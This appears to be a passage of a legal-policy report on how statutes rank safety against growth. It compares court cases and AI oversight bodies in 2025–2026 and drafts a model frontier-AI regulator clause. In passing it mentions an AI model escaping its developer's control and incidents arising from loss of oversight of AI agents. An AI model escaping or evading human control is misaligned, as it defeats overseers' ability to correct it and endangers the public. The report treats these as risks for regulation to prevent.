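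The court ruled in the children's favour. By the time of the hearing, the government had conceded that removing their mother would be disproportionate, and the court agreed that no other answer was possible. The mother's immigration history was "appalling", but the children weren't to blame for it.

The Supreme Court also considered which reasons may outweigh a child's interests. A UN committee had advised that, for children alone in a foreign country, only reasons based on other people's rights could do so, and general migration control could not. Lady Hale found that distinction difficult, because protecting a country's economy also protects individuals. But she accepted that a specific danger to other people may outweigh a child's interests more easily than a general threat to the economy. A drafter could go further by listing the reasons that may outweigh safety and omitting growth.

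### "Greater weight" in national parks and "special regard" for listed buildings

National parks in England and Wales have two statutory purposes: conserving and enhancing their natural beauty, wildlife and cultural heritage, and promoting opportunities for the public to understand and enjoy them. Section 11A of the *National Parks and Access to the Countryside Act 1949* requires public bodies to attach "greater weight" to conservation if the two purposes appear to conflict. Planners call this the Sandford principle. It has been policy since 1971 and law since 1995, according to Brendan Brett and Ned Westaway in *Zip-wires in caverns*.

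The High Court case *Friends of the Lake District v Lake District NPA* (2025) tested the rule on a plan to put zip wires in the caverns of a working quarry. In September 2023 the park authority refused permission, partly because traffic from up to 294 visitors a day might harm the landscape. It decided that jobs and public access to the caverns didn't outweigh the harm. The developer reapplied with essentially the same scheme and revised travel plans. In May 2024 the committee split three to three and approved it on the chair's casting vote.

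A local charity argued that where the two purposes can't be reconciled, conservation must always prevail. Mr Justice Mould refused to let it add this argument to its claim, partly because he thought it wrong. Brett and Westaway report that he held that Parliament had chosen to "tilt the balance" towards conservation but had left it to the authority to strike that balance. The authority could therefore conclude that the benefits of public access overrode the limited harm to the quarry's heritage. Brett and Westaway, who appeared for opposite sides, describe this as only the third case to examine the principle in any detail. The charity was considering an appeal, according to BBC News' *Legal bid to overturn zip wire plan fails*.

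A duty to give conservation "greater weight" may require little. Suppose an authority scores the harm to conservation at 3 and the benefit to visitors at 7. If it counts conservation double, the harm comes to 6, which is still less than the benefit. The Act doesn't fix the multiplier, so an authority that multiplied the conservation score by 1.01 would arguably comply.

The rule also applies only to conflicts between the two park purposes. A separate subsection requires a park authority to "seek to foster" the economic and social well-being of local communities while pursuing those purposes, and section 11A doesn't specify how much weight conservation should have against jobs. A safety clause modelled on this rule would have to name every goal that ranks below safety, including cost and growth.

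The duty to have "special regard" to preserving listed buildings and their settings is wider in this respect, because an official doesn't first have to find a conflict between two statutory purposes. The official must give preservation "considerable importance and weight" against any competing consideration, which in *Barnwell Manor* was renewable energy, but preservation can still be outweighed.

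### From "have regard to" to "seek to further"

Until December 2023, public bodies in England only had to "have regard to" the purposes of national parks. The Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 replaced this with a duty to "seek to further" them, and made a similar change for areas of outstanding natural beauty. Section 11A keeps the older wording for parks in Wales.

The High Court gave the first judgment on the new words in *New Forest National Park Authority v Secretary of State* (2025), a case about an extension to add a bedroom to Badger Cottage. The park's local plan limited extensions to 30% of a house's 1982 floor area. The cottage had already grown by about 56%, and the extension would take the total to about 76%. A planning inspector allowed it anyway, because it was modest, probably invisible to the public and harmless to the landscape.

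Mr Justice Mould, who also heard this case, accepted that Parliament had strengthened the duty. To "further" a purpose is to promote or facilitate it, so weighing the effect on the park as one factor among others is no longer enough. A planning authority must decide whether a proposal conflicts with the park's purposes. If it does, the authority must explain why permission is still justified, and may need to consider ways to reduce the harm or compensate for it. But the authority only has to "seek to" further the purposes, so it doesn't have to achieve them.

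The judge then made the duty easy to meet in ordinary cases by holding that a development satisfies it if it leaves the park unharmed. Natural England, the government's conservation adviser, had taken the view that public bodies should also look for ways to improve a protected landscape. He relied on a 1992 House of Lords decision about conservation areas, where planners must pay "special attention" to preserving or enhancing an area's character. The Lords had held that a development preserves an area if it does no harm.

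The inspector at Badger Cottage didn't mention the new duty. The High Court still upheld his decision, because courts judge compliance by the substance of the reasoning, and the challenger has to raise at least a substantial doubt about whether the official complied.

Cases are harder when a development does cause harm. The High Court's *Campaign for the Protection of Rural England v Secretary of State* (2025) concerned 165 homes in the High Weald, an area of outstanding natural beauty in south-east England. The housing secretary accepted that the homes would harm the landscape but approved them, and maintained that she had sought to further its conservation. The campaigners argued before the same judge that the law required her to refuse permission. His reasoning in the New Forest case is hard to reconcile with that argument, because it allows an authority to justify a development that conflicts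 with a park's purposes.

The new duty therefore requires officials to justify harm as well as consider it, which helps anyone trying to challenge a decision. Ministers can make regulations about how public bodies must comply, but had made none by June 2025. Brett and Westaway report suggestions that the duty may be repealed.

| Phrase | Judgment | Can the favoured goal lose? |
|---|---|---|
| "paramount consideration" | *J v C* (1969) | No, on questions of upbringing |
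| "first consideration" | *Suter v Suter* (1986) | Yes, where fairness between the spouses points the other way |
| "a primary consideration" | *ZH (Tanzania)* (2011) | Yes, to one strong consideration or several together |
| "greater weight" | *Friends of the Lake District* (2025) | Yes, if the benefits are large enough |
| "special regard" | *Barnwell Manor* (2014) | Yes, but only after receiving considerable weight |
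| "seek to further" | *New Forest* (2025) | Yes, if the decision-maker justifies the harm |

### How far the meanings carry over to a technical regulator

Judges sometimes use the interpretation of one statute to read another, as Mr Justice Mould did when he applied a reading from conservation area law to national parks, but those laws protect similar things in similar words. A law on chemical plants or medical devices would have less in common with the family and planning statutes, so a judge would probably treat cases on them only as guidance. The readings of "greater weight" and "seek to further" also come from one High Court judge in a single year, and a higher court could still change them.

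The inference most likely to carry over to a regulator's mandate is that a weaker word has a weaker meaning. In both *Suter* and *ZH (Tanzania)*, the judges compared the phrase before them with "paramount" and held the drafters to the word they had chosen. A drafter who makes safety "a primary consideration" will struggle to argue later that safety overrides growth.

"Paramount" may work badly in a regulator's mandate. A court deciding who should bring up a child has to place the child with somebody, so it can choose the best option for the child. A regulator can usually refuse permission, so if safety were paramount in the *J v C* sense, it might have to refuse almost everything, as under lexical priority. Welfare is also much broader than safety. It covers health, schooling, affection and money, so a family judge can weigh many competing benefits while considering only the child's welfare,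 whereas most of the benefits of a new power station have nothing to do with its safety.

Section 1 of the Adoption and Children Act 2002 makes the child's lifelong welfare paramount for adoption agencies as well as courts. But this priority applies only to decisions about adoption, just as the Children Act's applies only to decisions about a child's upbringing and property. If a regulator's mandate made safety paramount only in safety decisions, a company could use the blood-test case to argue that an order to hand over test records isn't one. Making safety paramount in all of the regulator's functions would prevent that argument.

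The same words may also give less protection when a regulator applies them. In custody cases the judge applies the ranking directly, but a judge reviewing a regulator's decision mostly lets the regulator decide how much weight to give each objective. *ZH (Tanzania)* was stricter partly because it was a human rights case, in which judges assess for themselves whether the interference with family life is proportionate. Someone living near a badly run chemical plant might not be able to rely on human rights law in the same way.

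The "unharmed" test from the New Forest case is the riskiest to borrow. An inspector can visit a cottage and see whether a new bedroom would spoil the view, but a technical regulator usually has only an estimated probability of harm. It could decide that one more approval adds so little risk that safety is left unharmed, and then make the same finding hundreds of times. The New Forest authority decides nearly 900 planning applications a year, and it warns in its local plan that many small extensions can cause "creeping suburbanisation". A drafter who tells a regulator to "seek to further" safety should also require it to assess each new risk together with the risks it has already approved.

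## The mandates of AI oversight bodies in 2025 and 2026

Few AI oversight bodies have a mandate as definite as a national park's. Most can test models, give advice or collect reports, but can't refuse or halt anything. Where a founding text mentions both safety and growth, it usually doesn't rank them.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute tests the most capable models, often before their release. The UK government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. No Act of Parliament defines its functions, and the government said in its founding paper that the institute was not a regulator. Ministers renamed it in February 2025, announcing the change under a headline about tackling AI risks "to unleash growth". The headline presented security work as a means to growth, but the renaming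 didn't give the institute a duty to promote growth or any legal powers.

Developers cooperate with the institute voluntarily. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the institute has "once again" been given access to major American models before release, which implies that it had lost access. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights believes no British regulator can test AI systems before release or block ones that pose unacceptable risks.

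The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, called for a single statutory oversight body that could issue codes of practice and impose sanctions. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says the committee also insisted that neither the new law nor the new regulator should compromise AI's potential to generate growth. The committee probably meant this as reassurance. If Parliament wrote that condition into the mandate, it would bind the regulator more tightly than a duty to have regard to growth, because refusing any profitable model compromises some growth.

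### The Information Commission's principal objective

Britain's data protection regulator has a statutory mandate, which affects AI because developers train models on personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the Information Commissioner with a corporate body, the Information Commission, and gives the regulator a two-part "principal objective". The first part is to secure "an appropriate level of protection for personal data", having regard to the interests of the people concerned, the organisations that use the data and others, and to the general public interest. The second is to promote public trust in how organisations use such data.

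A separate provision lists matters the regulator must have regard to when it considers them relevant. They include the desirability of promoting innovation and competition, as well as crime, public and national security, and children's need for special protection. Innovation is therefore only a factor to consider, much like the competitiveness of the food industry in Australian food law.

The objective itself is weaker than the Australian one, however, because an "appropriate" level of protection already takes companies' interests into account. If a developer wanted to train a model on millions of medical records, the Commission could decide that lighter safeguards were appropriate because the research was valuable, without having to say that innovation had outweighed protection.

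The regulator can order an organisation to stop processing personal data and can impose fines of up to £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice against Snap over My AI, a chatbot in the company's messaging app, because it thought Snap had assessed the privacy risks poorly. A final notice could have made Snap stop processing data for the chatbot in Britain, but the regulator closed the case after Snap improved its assessment. These powers cover only personal data, so the Commission could do nothing about a model that could help someone make a weapon if its developer had complied with data protection law.

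The previous government's version of the legislation would have let ministers set strategic priorities for the regulator. The 2025 Act omits this power, but steers under the Regulating for Growth Bill could have a similar effect.

### The October 2026 clause on AI and cyber security

On 19 October 2026 the UK government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and health. The amendment's purpose is to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

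Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models, and penalise those that refused. She writes that the developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier under the Bill. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He works for a company that monitors its own agents, and he thinks the clause does too little because firms would report near misses only voluntarily. An MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

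Both commentators could be right if a narrow event triggers wide powers. Neither describes a power to stop a model or a rule about safety and growth. The power to get information would still be useful, because the American aviation regulator couldn't act on a danger in the 737 MAX that Boeing's staff hadn't told it about. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming" at the start of December.

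### "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants much stronger powers. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

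The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or set risk thresholds. Others include no legal right to examine models, no mandatory incident reporting, and weak safeguards for irreversible model releases. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies.

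The committee proposes an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to independent checks. It could also pause high-risk training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down services "where risks cannot be controlled". It could therefore intervene before a company finished a model, which matters because some of the summer's incidents happened during testing.

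The committee divides the work among three bodies. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide what risks society should accept. The institute would give them technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting limits.

Neither the committee's summary nor the account by the Society for Computers & Law mentions a ranking of the regulator's goals. If the regulator had precise numerical limits, it might hardly need a ranking, because it would have to stop any model that exceeded them, whatever the model's economic value.

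But nobody can yet estimate a model's chance of causing a disaster with much confidence. The committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The regulator would often have to decide whether a risk was "controlled" without a reliable estimate. An official under pressure to approve a valuable model could then give growth considerable weight without breaching any limit. Ministers could also bring the regulator under the general growth duty by order unless the new Act prevented it.

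The report's main argument for safeguards is economic. The committee calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400bn larger after ten years, and argues that people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It also hopes that Britain can export AI testing services. These are decent reasons to have a regulator, but they don't help it decide cases where the safer choice would clearly cost money.

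### The government's response

Governments usually reply to select committee reports within two months. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave an early indication of the reply on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up mainly of select committee chairs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the transcript of his exchange with Byrne, who chairs the business committee. Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks, independent verification, and "AI for good", by which he meant maximising the benefits "while closing down the risks". Byrne said the principles echoed his committee's report.

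None of the four principles creates a regulator, although the first implies that somebody must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong. The fourth combines maximising AI's benefits with managing its risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* words the fourth principle differently, saying that the public should be confident AI is "a force for good, not harm", and leaves out maximising the benefits. The same press release announces a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, to unlock the technology's opportunities "while managing it safely". Like the old British medicines Bill, that wording does not rank its aims.

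The AI minister had been firmer before the report came out. In a letter of 23 September, Narayan (2026) told the business committee that the government's "overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people". The Food Standards Agency's chief executive also called her agency's duty to protect public health "overriding", but her statement was backed by statute, while a minister's letter is not legally binding.

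He was reluctant to legislate. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) reports that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because, in his view, copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer at the firm CMS told Breese that this overstated the law. Copyright is a poor substitute for a safety power because copyright owners mostly have to sue to enforce their rights, and developers can avoid infringement by getting licences.

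ITPro reports that in another speech the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

### The EU's AI Office

Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists the Act's goals in one sentence: to improve the internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while "ensuring a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights, and "supporting innovation". "Ensuring" is stronger than "supporting", which might help someone arguing for protection, but the article has no rule for conflicts between the goals.

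The market is prominent in Article 1 partly because the EU's powers are limited. The Act rests mainly on a treaty article about the internal market, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising that relied on the same power but didn't genuinely improve the market. An Article 1 that mentioned only safety might have led to a similar challenge. The treaty also requires the Commission to base its health and safety proposals on a high level of protection. Since EU judges have repeatedly put health before economic interests, they might well read Article 1 more protectively than its wording suggests.

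The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission also gave it the job of encouraging innovation and the use of AI in Europe. When the Office took shape in 2024, it had units for safety and for compliance, and others for innovation policy and for robotics. This dual mandate resembles the American aviation regulator's before the ValuJet crash, but many of the leading models come from American companies, so officials who want a European industry to succeed have less reason to be lenient with them than with a European developer.

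Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and, where "necessary and appropriate", request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Of the existing bodies in this section, the Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal means of getting a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. But it doesn't license models before release, so it would normally have to act after launch. Any measure must also be proportionate under general EU law, so a company could argue that a recall cost too much for the risk it removed.

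### American bodies and laws

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and said it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while ensuring that AI systems met national security standards. The centre tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which gives it a reason to be careful about publishing findings that a foreign regulator could use against an American company.

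The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Its budget is about $10m a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. It can't refuse or halt a model, so the order of its goals mostly affects what it chooses to test and say.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for dangers such as loss of control, and would ban companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part. Violations would cost at least $1m a day. The department would test, report and propose longer-term controls, and would have no duty under the bill to promote the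 industry. But the bill wouldn't stop a company that took part from deploying a system that failed the tests. The bill lapses in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it by then.

States have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation, but no official can block a release. The Act also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research and innovation, and assigns that work to a different part of the state government. California therefore separates promotion from oversight, unlike the EU.

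New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a frontier model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and dropped this ban, which was the state's only power under the bill to keep a model off the market.

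The choice of department may also matter. The 2011 law behind New York's Department of Financial Services requires its head to foster the growth of the state's financial industry and to keep firms sound. The growth duty concerns finance, so it probably has little legal effect on AI decisions. But an office inside an existing body can inherit that body's other duties, along with managers who are used to balancing them.

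Illinois's 2025 law on psychological services forbids companies to offer therapy by AI, and the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law aims to protect people who seek therapy and has no growth goal. A legislature can more easily leave growth out when it bans one use than when it regulates a whole technology.

The federal government has opposed much of this state legislation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and declared a policy of American "global AI dominance" under a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order can't change state statutes itself, but a court might strike one down if the task force sues.

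### India's "innovation over restraint"

India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, come closest to ranking growth first. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

Those opening words make the principle much weaker than its title. It works as a tie-breaker, so an official who thinks a model is seriously dangerous can reply that other things aren't equal, or that the innovation isn't "responsible". The principle matters most when the evidence is unclear. EU judges let an authority restrict a pesticide before anyone has proved it harmful, but an Indian official following the guidelines in a case of real doubt would allow the product.

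India's AI guidelines aren't binding, and they list trust as the first principle and safety as the last. They propose a governance group to coordinate policy and an AI Safety Institute to do research and testing, but neither would have the power to stop a model. Indian regulators keep their powers under other laws.

### Should an AI mandate mention growth?

People on most sides of this dispute agree that trust helps AI to spread. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer called for statutory principles for AI as a way to get both growth and public trust. The CBI, which represents British businesses, says firms will adopt AI faster when they are confident it is safe. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister told MPs that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off. They may all be right, but this is no reason to give a regulator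 a growth duty, because if safety produces growth, a regulator that pursues only safety will produce growth too.

Delay is a better reason. Smith points out that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that its defenders need the best ones quickly. In October somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a weakness in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. A regulator that considered only what a model might do wrong could block the tool that would find the next weakness. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

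The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must be due to other rules or companies' own plans. The percentages also don't show how long the delays lasted. Smith's example concerns security more than growth. A mandate could deal with it without mentioning the economy, by letting the regulator count the safety benefits of releasing a model.

Competition is harder to rank below safety. A large developer can afford tests that would bankrupt a start-up, so a regulator with only a safety goal might unknowingly help the biggest companies dominate the market. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) asked the government to make market competition "an explicit AI policy objective", partly to stop developers from shaping the rules to suit themselves. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications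 and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) adds that the committee thought policy focused too much on a narrow view of safety and that fears for human survival were exaggerated. The committee still wanted mandatory tests for high-risk models.

Its worry about competition has held up better than its view of the danger. In a letter of 29 November 2026, which Burnham read to the Liaison Committee, the AI Security Institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control them.

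Those who want growth kept out of the mandate can cite what former employees told the business committee about commercial pressure inside the companies, and about contracts and financial incentives that discouraged staff from raising concerns. Growth already has advocates among developers, investors and finance ministers. A regulator that also had to promote growth would add little to the economic case and would be less able to resist it.

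Uncertainty is the other main reason. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model is worth £2bn a year to the economy and a regulator wants three more months of tests, a delay that would cost £0.5bn. If the regulator must weigh that against a disaster that would do £1,000bn of harm, the tests are worthwhile only if they cut the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 2,000. The developer could support its estimate of the lost revenue with sales data, but nobody could say with any confidence whether the tests would cut the risk by 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. A regulator with an unranked mandate would often lose that argument for lack of evidence, whether or not the model was safe.

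The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily a regulator can correct them. An unnecessary delay does some harm to customers, and perhaps to security, but the regulator can lift it after three months. No regulator can retrieve a model once people have copied its weights around the world. This is a strong reason to disregard growth when deciding on irreversible releases, and a weaker one when the company could switch the service off the next day.

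The business committee's division of work is a reasonable compromise. Ministers would consider growth when deciding how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator would ignore growth when enforcing the limit they set. Ministers desperate for growth might set a loose limit, but they would have to do it publicly and defend it in Parliament. None of the existing bodies below works this way.

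| Body | Wording on safety and growth | Legal force | Power to refuse or halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, UK | Minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" | Government policy | None |
| Information Commission, UK | "appropriate level of protection"; have regard to innovation and competition | Statute | Can stop the processing of personal data |
| Ministers under the October 2026 AI clause, UK | Find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more | Bill | None in published descriptions |
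| Regulator proposed by the Commons committee, UK | Enforce ministers' limits on risk | Recommendation | Could pause training, prohibit deployment and suspend services |
| AI Office, EU | "promote the uptake" of AI "while ensuring a high level of protection" | Binding regulation | Can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US (since renamed) | "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and meet security standards | Executive policy | None |
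| Department of Energy programme, US | Test advanced systems for serious dangers | Bill | Deployment banned for companies that don't take part |
| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general, California | Receive incident reports; enforce transparency | Statute | None, only penalties |
| Office in the Department of Financial Services, New York | Oversee developers' safety plans and reports | Statute, from January 2027 | None, only penalties |
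| Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, Illinois | Protect people who seek therapy | Statute | Enforces a ban on therapy by AI |
| AI Governance Group, India | "Innovation over Restraint", other things being equal | Non-binding guidelines | None |

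## A safety-first clause for a frontier AI regulator

The main wordings that legislators have tried, from roughly the weakest to the strictest, have fared very differently in court and in politics.

| Wording | What it obliges | Have courts enforced it? | How it lost force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "have regard to" or "due regard" | Considering the goal | Yes, but only as a duty to consider (*Bracking*) | Ministers considered again and made the same decision |
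| Secondary growth objective (British finance) | Pursuing growth only in ways that also advance a primary objective | No British case known; EU judges left the European Central Bank wide freedom under a similar ranking | The regulator can describe a concession to growth as good for stability |
| "special regard" | Giving the goal considerable weight | Yes (*Barnwell Manor*) | Large benefits can still outweigh it |
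| "the most important consideration" (Australian aviation) | Ranking safety above each other factor | Yes, in support of a cautious regulator | Other factors can combine to outweigh safety |
| "priority over" listed duties (British air traffic) | Putting safety above those duties | No case known | The list omits some duties |
| "highest priority" (American aviation and trucking) | Considering safety as the first priority | The court in *Public Citizen* relied on a narrower health duty | Regulators kept comparing costs and delegating checks |
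| "paramount" (British family law) | Letting the child's welfare decide | Yes (*J v C*) | Courts limited the questions it covers |
| "adequate protection" (American nuclear law) | Meeting a minimum whatever the cost | Yes (*Union of Concerned Scientists*) | The regulator can define the minimum narrowly |
| "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" (American pesticides) | Keeping only approvals that the agency has found safe | Yes (*Regan*) | The agency put off its decision for years |
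| "requisite to protect the public health" (American air quality) | Setting limits without considering cost | Yes (*Whitman*) | A president postponed a stricter limit |
| "not jeopardize" (American endangered species) | Stopping a project whatever the cost | Yes (*Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*) | Congress exempted the dam |

Judges were most willing to enforce wordings that they could apply by answering a yes-or-no question, but Congress soon made an exception to the strictest of these. To last, a clause probably needs to set a minimum that a judge can check and legally allow companies to argue about the cost of requirements beyond it.

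### Published proposals

Few published proposals for an AI regulator have both. The weakest on safety comes from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (November 2023 text) would create an AI Authority that must "have regard to" a long list of principles. The list includes safety, security and robustness, but also whether a restriction on business "enhances UK international competitiveness". If judges followed the planning cases, the Authority could consider safety and give it almost no weight. Its functions don't include refusing or halting a model, and a minister could rewrite them, or dissolve the Authority, by regulations that both Houses approve. Lord Holmes reintroduced the Bill in March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading.

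Lord Harper, another Conservative, doesn't want a single AI regulator. In the Lords debate of June 2026, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said existing regulators should adopt principles for AI "balanced against their existing duties on growth and innovation". Each regulator would then decide for itself how to rank those principles against growth.

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it sets no minimum level of mitigation. In a hypothetical case, a model with a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1,000bn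 disaster would pass if it brought $20bn of benefits a year, because the expected annual loss is $10bn.

The bill's emergency power is stricter. The Commerce Secretary may suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the section doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the benefits.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, circulated a draft bill that would make it harder for the government to halt a model. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1bn in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. Charlie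 Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The Center for AI Policy (2025), an American research and advocacy group, came closer to a safety floor with its model Responsible AI Act. Developers of the largest models would need a permit before deploying them. Independent auditors would have to certify that the safeguards against catastrophe were sufficient, and a new Frontier AI Administration could demand more safeguards before issuing a permit. The group's announcement leaves open whether the Administration could consider economic growth when deciding what was sufficient.

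### The model clause

The clause below is this report's own draft for a British Act. The Act would also have to define frontier models, create the regulator, and give it powers to inspect and fine developers.

1. The Regulator's primary objective is to prevent severe harm by ensuring that frontier models meet the safety floor. "Severe harm" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than £1bn of loss or damage to property, to which a frontier model materially contributes through one event or a series of connected events, however slowly the harm develops.

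2. The primary objective applies to all the Regulator's functions and prevails over every other duty, objective or consideration, in this or any other Act. It does not require the Regulator to refuse a model that meets the safety floor.

3. A model meets the safety floor if the developer shows with reasonable certainty that the model, with its safeguards and in its proposed use, will not materially contribute to severe harm. No developer may release a frontier model, or make a change that could materially raise its risk, without the Regulator's approval. The Regulator must approve a model that meets the floor, with or without conditions, and must refuse any other. When it applies the floor, the Regulator:
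   - must consider the model's risk together with the risks of models already approved;
   - must assume that users will remove the safeguards, if the developer could not reverse the release;
   - must not accept the existence of a similar model elsewhere as sufficient proof of safety.

The Regulator may instead allow named users up to 90 days' access to a model that does not meet the floor, if it can withdraw that access and finds that their use would prevent more severe harm than it would cause. Regulations approved by both Houses may make the floor stricter but not looser.

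4. When the Regulator chooses among options that all meet the safety floor, it must, so far as reasonably possible, facilitate competition and long-term economic growth. It must not consider growth or anyone's commercial interests when it applies the floor, refuses approval, orders a halt or enforces this Act.

5. Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 does not apply to the Regulator. Nor does any other growth duty, or any steer, guidance or recommendation about growth, whenever made, unless an Act expressly amends this paragraph.

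6. If the Regulator has reasonable grounds to suspect that a frontier model does not meet the safety floor, it may immediately halt the model's training, internal use or release, even if the evidence is incomplete or disputed and nobody has yet suffered harm. A halt ends after 60 days unless the Regulator hears the developer and finds that the developer has still not shown that the model meets the floor.

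7. Whenever the Regulator considers growth, it must publish within 30 days the options it compared, why each met the safety floor, and how its choice affects the risk of severe harm. It must also publish its reasons for every refusal and halt, and any message from a minister about a particular model. It may withhold details that would help someone to cause harm. A late or incomplete statement does not invalidate a halt.

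### Defining the harm and its priority

A regulator with one primary objective can't meet its mandate by serving an easier goal, as the Financial Conduct Authority can when a rule helps competition but not consumers. The definition of "severe harm", which critics may call too hard to write, only has to separate disasters from faults that courts and other regulators can handle. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since setting it at 50 deaths doesn't make 49 acceptable. The figures of 50 people and $1bn already appear in California's statutory definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, and in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft.

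The model clause covers more harms than the American FRONTIER Act, which requires the deaths or damage to arise from "a single incident". If criminals used one AI model to attack 60 hospitals in separate incidents and each attack killed one patient, the Act's definition might not apply. The words "however slowly" avoid the kind of argument that Australian health groups have had for years over whether food safety includes diet-related disease. Among financial losses, the clause covers only loss or damage to property, so a firm that loses its customers to a cheaper AI service hasn't suffered severe harm.

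The priority in paragraph 2 covers duties "in this or any other Act" because the air traffic clause in the Transport Act 2000 lists the duties it overrides and misses some. The priority also covers all the regulator's functions, because a developer could otherwise argue that an order to hand over records isn't a safety decision. The parties made a similar argument about blood tests in family law.

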